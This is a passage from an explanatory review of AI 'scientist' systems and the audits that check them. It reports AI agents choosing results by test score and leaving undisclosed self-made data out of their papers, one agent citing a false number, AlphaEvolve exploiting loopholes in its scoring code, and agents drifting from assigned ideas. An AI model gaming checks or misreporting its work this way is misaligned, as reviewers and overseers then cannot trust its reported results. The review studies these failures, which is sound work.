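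The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer is a language model (o4-mini in the Nature paper) that reads the manuscript, writes five independent reviews following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and then combines them into a decision to accept or reject. It does not search the literature. Lu and colleagues chose this design to mirror how human reviewers usually work, but the score can therefore reflect only the manuscript and what the model learned in training.

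### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

To test the automated reviewer, Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of the ICLR conference. They took the human baseline from an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021, where two independent committees judged the same papers. They treated the first committee's decisions as correct and counted how often the second disagreed. The second committee rejected 107 of the 206 papers that the first had accepted and accepted 96 of the 558 that the first had rejected.

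| | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

A false positive here is a paper that the reviewer accepts and the conference rejected. Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for the papers that should be accepted and one for those that should be rejected:

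balanced accuracy = [(1 − false negative rate) + (1 − false positive rate)] / 2

The human committee accepted 48% of good papers and rejected 83% of weak ones, an average of 65.5%. On 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer had the same average, but it accepted 83% of good papers and rejected 48% of weak ones. The model's training data ended before 2025, so it can't have memorised those decisions. Sakana AI, the company that led the project, says the reviewer "matches human performance". That is true of the average, but people mostly err by rejecting good papers, while the model mostly errs by accepting weak ones.

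These errors are not equally serious for a pipeline that can write papers cheaply. The first version spent roughly $10 to $15 per paper. Suppose a pipeline writes 1,000 papers, of which 50 deserve acceptance, and each reviewer makes errors at the same rates as in its test.

| Reviewer | Good papers accepted (of 50) | Weak papers accepted (of 950) | Share of accepted papers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
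| Automated Reviewer, 2025 rates | about 42 | 494 | 8% |
| Human committee | 24 | about 162 | 13% |

The Automated Reviewer accepts more of the good papers, but it also accepts three times as many weak ones. More than 90% of the papers it accepts are weak, which is only slightly less than the 95% that were weak before review.

Making several attempts at the same idea makes this worse. If a pipeline writes five versions of a weak paper and the reviewer's verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.48⁵, or about 97%. With the human rate, it is about 61%. Both figures are probably too high, because the versions share flaws and the verdicts would therefore not be independent.

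The false positive rate is high partly because the reviewer is lenient. Its error rates on the 2025 papers imply that it accepted about two-thirds of the sample, while the conference had accepted 44%. In a test on older papers, Lu and colleagues told the reviewer to reject when uncertain. The false positive rate fell from 0.45 to 0.18, but the false negative rate rose from 0.15 to 0.41. They did not adopt the instruction, because it barely changed balanced accuracy. With the stricter prompt's error rates, however, about 15% of the accepted papers in the example would be good, slightly more than with a human committee. A pipeline that produces mostly weak papers should probably use the stricter prompt.

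Even a stricter reviewer would be predicting a committee's decision, and the NeurIPS experiment shows how unreliable such decisions are. The test may also have been too easy, because Lu and colleagues had the final versions of accepted papers, which authors had revised after review, but the original submissions of rejected papers.

The reviewer's scores also serve as a measure of progress. They rise when The AI Scientist runs on newer models or carries out more experiments per paper. Averaging partly cancels out errors in individual verdicts, so this trend may well reflect better research. But newer models could produce a similar trend just by writing more convincingly.

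### Reviewers that look for errors

Another way to test an AI reviewer is to plant errors in real papers and count how many it finds. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in recent astrophysics and machine learning papers, including sign errors, percentages that add up to more than 100, and misquoted sources.

The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two small models built for reviewing found less than 3% in either field, although one had been trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. Their size may explain much of this, but the result suggests that a model can learn to write like a reviewer without learning to find mistakes.

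Zubeldia and colleagues also built a reviewer that checks equations with computer algebra, tests numerical claims by running code, and reads the cited papers. It found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors, significantly more than any other system. It found 76.7% of the machine-learning errors, while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions but no tools found 81.1%. The tools helped most with astrophysics citations, where the reviewer found 46.7% of the errors and no other system found more than 26.7%.

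These reviewers could replace parts of the Automated Reviewer's judgment with local checks. But the researchers planted the errors in the manuscripts, so a careful reader could in principle find them there or in the cited work. The leaked text in The AI Scientist's language-modelling experiments, by contrast, was in the code.

### The workshop trial

With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three papers from the second version to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop that invites negative results. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

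People selected the papers but did not edit them. They checked whether each idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and faithfully implemented the idea, and whether the manuscript was properly formatted.

| Submitted paper | Ideas to choose from | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training networks to combine known parts | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 | Above the bar |
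| Effects of wrong labels | 25 (shared pool) | 6 | 7 | Below |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below |

The successful paper scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, but the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of every three typical papers would have got in. The main conference accepted 32%, and the team judged that none of its three papers met that standard.

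Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because the pipeline would have produced the same three papers without it, along with many others. This is true, but someone would still have had to find those three among the others. Here people made that selection, partly by checking whether the code did what the paper claimed. The pipeline's only check of this is another model's comments on the code. The counts in the table also differ from the earlier account by Yamada and colleagues, who mention only about 40 ideas in total, so it is unclear how much filtering took place.

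The successful paper tested a penalty meant to help a network solve new arithmetic problems by recombining familiar parts, and reported that the penalty didn't help. Yamada and colleagues later examined the code and found that about 57% of the test problems had also appeared in the training data. A network can answer those from memory, which leaves the penalty less room to improve the results. The reported failure may therefore be little evidence about whether the idea works.

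The reviewers could not have seen this in the manuscript. The paper also described its method so unclearly that the reviewer who gave it a 7 misunderstood it. The reviewer's summary said the penalty applies to the network's hidden state, which is its running memory of the problem, but in the code it applies to the representation of each input symbol. Negative results need especially careful checking, because a good idea can fail when the test is faulty.

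The Automated Reviewer rated all three papers below the conference standard. After the researchers adjusted its prompt for a workshop, it rated only the successful paper above the workshop standard. This matches the human reviewers, but picking one paper at random would have matched them a third of the time.

### Google's tournament of hypotheses

Co-Scientist, a Google system described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), proposes hypotheses for human scientists to test. It is a group of agents, all running on Gemini 2.0. After a scientist states a research goal, one agent generates hypotheses from the literature, another criticises them using web search, and a third groups similar ones and removes duplicates. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs by simulating a scientific debate and picks a winner.

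The results feed into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. In its standard form, a hypothesis A with rating R_A should beat a hypothesis B with rating R_B with probability

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A has 1,400 points and B has 1,200, A should win about 76% of the time. If B wins, 24 points move from A to B under a common setting from chess, compared with 16 if the two had started with equal scores.

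A rating therefore measures how often a hypothesis wins debates against the others in the pool, so a false hypothesis will rank first if all of them are false.

Across 203 research goals, hypotheses that Co-Scientist produced later in a run were rated higher than earlier ones. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses also came to be rated higher than the experts' own best guesses. But the ratings depend on debates about the hypotheses, and the system rewrites its top-ranked hypotheses and passes lessons from those debates back to the other agents. This could make later hypotheses better science or only better at winning debates, and the ratings can't show which. Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

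Experts also ranked Co-Scientist's answers to 11 of these goals against those of three ordinary models, from 1 for best to 4 for worst. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but the experts' preference was slight, since random ordering would give an average of 2.5.

### What the laboratory found

Experiments provide much stronger evidence. Most of them tested whether existing drugs stop cells of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, from growing in a dish. Two drugs show synergy if they work better together than their separate effects predict.

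| Hypotheses | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs with some earlier evidence | 5 | 3 inhibited the cells |
| Leukaemia drugs without earlier preclinical evidence | 3 | 1 inhibited the cells |
| Leukaemia drug combinations | 7 | 5 showed synergy in one cell line, 3 in another, 2 in both |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | 3 | Drugs for 2 of them reduced scarring in lab-grown tissue |

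Several hypotheses that had passed both the tournament and expert review failed in laboratory tests. The tests also provided more detail than a ranking could. KIRA6, the only success among the drugs without earlier evidence, halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while non-leukaemia cells needed 180 nanomolar. A cancer drug should have this kind of selectivity. But two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug would harm the non-leukaemia cells before it worked against those lines.

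A result in a dish is also only an early test. Binimetinib, one of the three successes in the first row, stopped most of the leukaemia lines at very low concentrations, but when used on its own in a trial with heavily treated patients, it had shown limited efficacy. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in treatment, which these experiments did not test.

For the single drugs and the liver targets, experts chose what to test from the top of Co-Scientist's ranking. These successes show that the system and the experts together can find promising candidates. Without low-ranked candidates for comparison, the results don't show how much the tournament contributed.

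In another test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. They already had an answer from their own experiments but had not published it, so the system could not have copied it from a paper on the finding. Within two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer: the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. However, this was a single question, and the researchers who chose it knew that it had a good answer.

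### Closing the loop with the laboratory

Newer pipelines do more of the work that follows a hypothesis. On 19 May 2026, Nature published papers on Co-Scientist and on Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Clinical Laboratory International reports that one of Robin's agents analysed measurements of cells and gene activity by itself, and that human analysts using the same raw data later confirmed its conclusions. Robin also suggested follow-up studies, which, according to Nature Asia, identified possible new drug targets.

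This kind of confirmation checks a step that the Automated Reviewer has no access to. Repeating the analysis from raw data can reveal that a conclusion doesn't follow from the measurements, even when the report reads well, but finding a fault in the experiment itself would require repeating the experiment.

In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), Schmidgall and colleagues connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor that grows thin materials from vapour. The system designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered compounds, and the reactor produced a layered material with key structural similarities to them.

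## What checks of automated research have found

Most of the evidence about automated scientists so far comes from the people who built them. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran an early independent test, described in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran the first version of The AI Scientist on GPT-4o and asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They supplied a working program and two example ideas, and the system added ten of its own.

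Five of the twelve experiments failed because the coding assistant couldn't fix its own errors. The other seven led to papers, each costing about $6 in model fees. Four of these papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

One experiment concerned cross-validation, which tests a model by splitting the data into k parts and holding out each part in turn. A variant called e-fold saves energy by running fewer rounds. The system's plan was to test e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2 throughout and never reran the ordinary method for comparison. The results still made e-fold appear more accurate, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because e-fold can at best match the ordinary method.

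The system labelled all twelve ideas as novel, although several were well known. It also scored each idea for interestingness, but Beel and colleagues saw no sign that the score affected what it did next. Another paper claimed an advance in energy efficiency partly because training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use rose.

This one small test turned up three different faults. A result can be false, true but already known, or true and new but worthless. Repeating the work can expose a false result, and finding the right earlier paper can show that a result was already known. Deciding whether a result is worth having takes judgement, though few people would disagree about the saved second.

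The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers but missed their most serious flaws. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted, so its verdicts are weak evidence of a paper's quality. The later Automated Reviewer instead accepted weak papers.

These figures are mainly of historical interest, because the model is old and the test covered only one data set and one template. Later audits looked for faults that remain even when the code runs.

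### Traps for an automated scientist

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed tests to expose faults in the second version of The AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, another system that runs experiments on a research task and writes a report. They invented a task so that no model could have learned the answers in training. The systems had to develop a method for sorting strings of coloured shapes into accepted and rejected ones according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

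In one trial, each system chose four of 20 data sets on which to test its method. Luo and colleagues had graded the data sets by difficulty and hid the grades from the systems. When The AI Scientist was given only the names, it chose about equally from all five levels of difficulty. When it was also given the best earlier score on each data set, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%. Agent Laboratory favored neither easy nor hard data sets. In 82% of its selections, it took the first four on the list.

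Luo and colleagues also tested whether systems use the test answers during training. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a method that has learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported 97% to 100%. They found no sign that it had looked at the answers. It had instead tested its methods on smaller or invented data sets of its own, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

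The systems could also choose between two equally valid measures of success, and flipped labels made results look worse on one of them. Neither system consistently picked the measure that made its results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist sometimes replaced both with measures of its own.

The clearest fault was in how the systems selected results. Researchers normally develop a method on training and validation data and save the test data for one final measurement. If they choose among many methods by test score, they partly select for luck. Suppose 20 worthless methods each guess the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no test questions. Each scores 50% on average, but the best of the 20 will typically score about 53%, so reporting only that one makes a worthless method look slightly better than chance.

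To see how the systems chose, Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by training and validation results. In the control condition, the test scores followed the same ranking. In the other condition, the researchers reversed the test scores, so the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The table shows how often each system picked each experiment as best.

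| Rank in training and validation | The AI Scientist, control | The AI Scientist, reversed | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The AI Scientist never picked the worst experiment in the control condition, but picked it about half the time when that experiment had the best test score. This shows that test scores strongly influence the system's choice, but doesn't show how much they inflate the results in finished papers. The problem looks easy to fix, since a developer could hide the test scores until the system has chosen.

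### The paper alone, or the paper with its logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect these faults when given either the paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code. Half of the 200 projects for each fault contained it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of data sets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
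| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading measure of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The checker did no better than chance when it had only the paper. Comparing this with its results from the logs and code is somewhat unfair, because the researchers had to plant some of the faults. For example, they mixed test data into training by editing a project's code and logs, which need not have left any trace in the text. However, real faults of this kind need not leave a trace there either. The checker still raised false alarms on 30% of the sound projects when it also had the logs and code. More generally, a model reviewer can judge an unsound paper to be sound because it is well written.

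### Kosmos, checked statement by statement

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a data set and a broad research objective and runs for up to 12 hours. Some of its agents analyse the data while others read the literature. Every statement in its final reports cites either code or a paper, so readers can check individual claims. Its developers, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025, *Kosmos*), had independent scientists check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists did not see the cited code or papers. They had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

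| Basis of the statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Interpretations were accurate less often than the overall figure suggests, and this weakness matters most because a claimed discovery is usually an interpretation. The percentages imply that the sample contained only 19 interpretations, 11 of them accurate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

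One Kosmos report drew an overstated conclusion from a sound analysis. Kosmos studied chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice and correctly found changes in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It concluded that the cells were recycling old nucleotides rather than making new ones. But the data showed only how much of each substance was present, not how fast cells were making it, so Mitchener and colleagues say Kosmos couldn't definitively conclude that the cells weren't making new nucleotides.

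### Right answers with wrong explanations

In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) studied faulty interpretations in a simulation where the right explanation was known. Muons and electrons pass a light detector buried in ice, and an agent has to find a way to tell them apart by when their light arrives. One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. At ten metres, that share is 37% for muons and 17% for electrons, because a muon's straight track produces a sharp first flash.

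Three of the five agents that worked without hints computed a similar-sounding measure, the share of photons in the first 20% to 25% of the event's duration. At ten metres, the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. This separated the particles well, but the agents wrongly explained that electrons produce the sharper first flash, when in fact muons do.

The measure misled them because electrons produce many more photons, including a few late ones that stretch the event. Suppose nearly all the photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds and one arrives after 80. The first quarter of the event lasts 20 nanoseconds and includes almost all the photons. Without the late photon, it would last only 2.5 nanoseconds and include far fewer. At 25 metres the difference between the particles disappeared, with 51% for both.

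In total, Eulig found results that looked right but had a wrong or overstated explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 runs with two other models. When the instructions included the good measure, all five agents used it correctly, so the difficulty was finding and explaining it. Another five agents received a false hint that electrons have the higher share of early photons, and all five rejected it after looking at the data. One of them then chose a different measure and defended it by claiming that muons have a natural spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.7.

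Testing claims under conditions the agent hadn't tried exposed the explanations that were too general. Eulig had to recompute the results with the correct measure to catch the rest, but nobody has that measure for a real discovery. All 28 runs were on one task, so they don't show how common the problem is.

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) tests whether an agent gives up a familiar law when the evidence contradicts it. In the paper's simulated worlds, gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2, and drag grows with speed to the power of 1.6 instead of in direct proportion. The agent sees measurements with neutral names and reports a law. One test runs the reported law on unseen data, and another compares it with the true law.

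| Altered law | Trials | Predicted unseen data well | Recovered the true law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gravity | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| All altered worlds | 20 | 8 | 5 |

In one drag trial, the agent's analysis suggested that drag rose with speed to the power of about 1.54, but the agent reported drag proportional to speed because that was simpler. The reported law passed the prediction test anyway. If the two laws agree at a speed of 1, they differ by less than 15% between 0.8 and 1.2, but at a speed of 3 the proportional law gives only about half the true force. A test over a narrow range of speeds will therefore hardly distinguish them.

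In the gravity trials, agents usually found the right law but got the orbits wrong, probably because small errors in their other numbers built up over many orbits. Agents sometimes followed the evidence, as when one used the slow turning of the orbit to rule out the familiar law. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned trials, and just two of the completed ones used unaltered laws, so he does not claim that familiarity caused the errors. Preferring a simpler law is also often good scientific practice.

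### Ideas that somebody had already had

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, recruited 13 experts and told them to presume that model-written research documents were copied and to look for the sources. The 50 documents included ten papers from The AI Scientist, four published examples from Si and colleagues' idea generator, and 36 new proposals from a cheaper run of the same generator. The experts gave a document a 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if a significant part of the method came from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed.

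The source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Another six documents had such scores, but their source authors could not be reached. Counting them would raise the share to 36%. The confirmed cases included three of The AI Scientist's ten papers and two of the four examples from Si and colleagues. The experts considered only two of the 50 documents completely original.

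The source authors might have been too quick to see their own work in a proposal, but they did not always agree with the experts. The published counts suggest that their replies lowered six of 18 scores to below 4. The larger weakness is that the study did not put human-written proposals through the same search. Experts told to presume copying would probably find some in those too, so the study can't show whether models copy more than people do.

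In Si and colleagues' study, experts rated ideas from this generator as more novel than human ones. Their task was to score proposals rather than look for sources, and a reader who doesn't know the earlier paper can't recognise the overlap. The generator's automatic check, which searches Semantic Scholar for similar papers, did little to help. It discards only about 1% of proposals, and all the documents that scored 5 had passed such a check.

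Gupta and Pruthi call these cases plagiarism, but a model may have arrived at the same method without drawing on a particular paper, and they can't always tell which happened. In both cases the method already existed, so a search that keeps it as new hasn't discovered anything.

### Good engineering, weak papers

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* argues that without a specific goal, systems told only to do science tend to produce undirected discoveries with little scientific value. The developers therefore give their system one published paper and tell it to improve on the paper's method, though a clear goal doesn't ensure that the system will stick to it.

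Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, followed four ideas through a pipeline of six agents, with Claude Code running the experiments. They chose the ideas after asking the researchers who wrote the underlying papers for advice. Three of the four attempts failed. In one, the agent was supposed to combine two methods for planning in simulated worlds, but it ran into time limits after 1% of the training steps and switched to a simpler, more familiar method. Even if the new code worked, it no longer tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra saw this kind of drift from the original idea in all three failed attempts.

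The fourth attempt produced a paper showing that a plausible way of detecting attempts to bypass a language model's safety rules doesn't work well. It was one of 48 papers accepted out of 254 at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. One of the three AI reviewers scored it a strong accept and identified no significant weaknesses. The other two and the human reviewer gave it a borderline accept, and the human found its scope limited. People had stopped failed experiments and toned down the paper's claims, so the process was not fully automatic.

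The strongest recent evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished conference submissions, then asked researchers who had written the submissions to review the results. One question was how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when new data differ systematically from the data previously given to a model for tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and additional computing power for experiments.

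The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
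| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, but they did so too quickly, after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. They started with their most ambitious ideas, which the reviewers considered reasonable and similar to the reviewers' own early ideas, and ended with their weakest. The agent working on changed data rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which its reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Like a faulty success test in OMNI-EPIC, an experiment too small to detect a real effect can make a search abandon a good idea.

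The agents also had access to model reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts but listed them alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether that reviewer would have recognised a good one.

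Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent found a real data set, but its experiments were again too small and its paper made no novel contribution. The agent also spent the whole model budget in just over two days.

The reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team were also known to be sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team discloses this and has released the reviews. Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the team plans to test stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

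### What can be said in defence

Human research also fails checks. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, cites a 2015 project in which only 36% of psychology studies replicated, and a survey of 1,500 scientists in which over 70% had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment. The first figure isn't comparable with Kosmos's 79.4%, because replicating a study means collecting new data, while Kosmos's checkers could often analyse the same data again. None of the audits of automated research applied the same checks to human research, so they establish that automated research has these faults but not that it has more of them. The study of executed ideas did compare the two, and found that the model's ideas lost more of their appeal than the human ideas once researchers had tried them.

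The systems have also improved. Coding errors stopped 42% of the experiments in Beel and colleagues' test, whereas the agents in the 2026 study handled complicated software for days. Before that study, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. An AI reviewer gave papers from Jr. AI Scientist a score of 5.75, compared with 3.30 and 2.75 for papers from the two versions of The AI Scientist. Jr. AI Scientist's developers still found failures when they checked its papers themselves.

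Some automated findings have held up. Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three reproduce findings from manuscripts that Kosmos had not accessed, and they say the other four are new. In the study of cooled mice, Kosmos's estimates for the 15 substances that changed most agreed almost perfectly with the original researchers' estimates, and it reached the same main explanation. This is good evidence that Kosmos can analyse data correctly. As with Robin, though, both analyses used the same measurements, so their agreement doesn't test the experiment itself.

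Mo accepts that human science was already failing many checks, but argues that agents make the problem harder. Colleagues can question a human author, whose reputation suffers if the work is wrong, whereas an agent has no reputation to lose and its account of what it did may be inaccurate. Mo therefore wants automatic records of the evidence behind each claim, though the origin of an idea can remain obscure. In a collaboration on knot theory, for example, neural networks found patterns that nobody could fully explain, and mathematicians turned them into conjectures and proved them.

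## Open-ended search with a proof, a program test or a measurement at each step

In the knot-theory collaboration, a pattern became a theorem only when mathematicians proved it. Some search systems apply a similarly strict test to every candidate, so none survives just because a model rates it highly. These systems still keep a varied archive of parents from which to generate new candidates.

Most of these systems have a top-level objective, such as finding the largest set with a certain property. They can therefore test Stanley and Lehman's claim that a search should keep unpromising candidates as stepping stones, but they provide little evidence on their other claim, that a search can do without an objective.

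### Evolving programs that build mathematical objects

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, the best-known early system of this kind, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of its problems concerned cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, each a list of n digits that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points have digits that add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. The points 00, 11 and 22 don't, because the digits in both positions add up to 3.

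FunSearch evolved only a short function that gave each point a priority. Fixed code then went through the points in order of priority and added each one unless it completed a forbidden triple. The function's score was the size of the finished set. Every order gives four points when n = 2, but the order matters when n = 8, where FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. A few lines of code can check that the set contains no forbidden triple.

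The system kept its candidate programs in several separate populations so that one early success couldn't take over the whole search. From time to time, it replaced the weakest populations with descendants of programs from the stronger ones.

DeepMind followed FunSearch in 2025 with AlphaEvolve. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of model calls, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions. In each round, a language model reads some of the better programs, along with any advice from the user, and writes variations on them. An evaluator, usually code the user supplies, runs and scores each variation, and high-scoring programs become parents for later variations.

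Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that search for an object instead of programs that construct it directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore start millions of fast trials. A program that makes only fine adjustments helps only near the end of the search, so the final object often comes from a chain of quite different programs.

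They also used a second mode, in which a program had to construct the object for any size and the evaluator tested the program on many sizes. This is harder, but the result is more likely to contain a pattern that mathematicians can understand and prove.

### Sixty-seven problems

AlphaEvolve's first results included faster ways to multiply matrices. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that, across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14. For 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's method twice. Expanding the products algebraically and comparing the result with the right answer shows whether such a method is correct.

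Georgiev and colleagues then tried it on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They also report the problems where it fell short.

The work on Kakeya and Nikodym sets shows how much the improvements varied. A Kakeya set over a finite number system contains a line in every direction. A Nikodym set contains, for every point in the space, a line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. The aim is to make both kinds of set as small as possible.

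| Problem | What AlphaEvolve contributed | How people or programs confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Kakeya sets, 3 dimensions | Slightly smaller sets than the best known | One AI system wrote proofs, and in one case another turned the proof into Lean |
| Kakeya sets, 4 dimensions | Matched the two leading terms of the known bound, with a possible small gain after them | The mathematicians checked the proof by hand |
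| Kakeya sets, 5 dimensions | Matched the two leading terms and refined the rest | The mathematicians checked the proof by hand |
| Nikodym sets, 3 or more dimensions | A complicated construction that people simplified into a better one | A separate human-written paper gives the proof |
| Nikodym sets, 2 dimensions | Worse than the known result until the prompt mentioned that a better one existed | The target was already in the literature |

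The hint in the last row gave only the size that was possible, with no method for reaching it. AlphaEvolve then immediately began finding much better sets and eventually matched the known size. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it. Its results therefore depend partly on good advice, and a comparison with unaided search would have to take that into account.

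They conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a genuinely new idea. This success is narrower than the word "discovery" might suggest, but the constructions are real and anyone can test them.

### Loopholes in the scoring code

An exact test protects a search only if the code implements it exactly. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit flaws in the evaluator, for instance when a condition had to hold at infinitely many points but the code checked only finitely many. In other experiments, it exploited unreliable answers from a cheap language model.

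Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the search rewards a low average. The code checks the function only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

f(x) = 1 − 1.5 · sin²(10πx)

equals 1 at every checked point, but halfway between them it falls to −0.5. Its average is 0.25, so it scores better than a constant 1 and breaks the rule ten times. Checking more points would catch this function but not one that oscillates faster. Only a proof, or a method that bounds the function between the points, removes the loophole.

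The better a search optimises, the more often it will find such flaws. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images exploited a classifier in the same way. But a mathematician can say exactly what the grid check missed and fix the check, whereas retraining the classifier also made it reject good pictures.

An exact test can also be a poor guide for the search. One problem asked for cylinders that all touch each other. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but it gives no credit for pairs that nearly touch. Georgiev and colleagues instead used the distances between cylinders, and the search worked faster and better. The distances guide the search, while success still depends on whether every pair touches. Distance to the exit played the same guiding role in the maze, where success meant reaching the exit, but there it misled the search.

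### Weaker coding agents as ancestors

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a similar loop in *Darwin Gödel Machine* to improve a coding agent, which is a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The agent modifies its own source code, and a benchmark of programming tasks scores the result. The language model stays the same, so the improvements come from better tools and working methods, such as more precise file editing.

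A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent. Any agent in the archive can be chosen as a parent, but agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to be. The best agent's lineage included modifications that lowered the score.

The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check whether a repair works. The search used part of it. The middle two figures are approximate.

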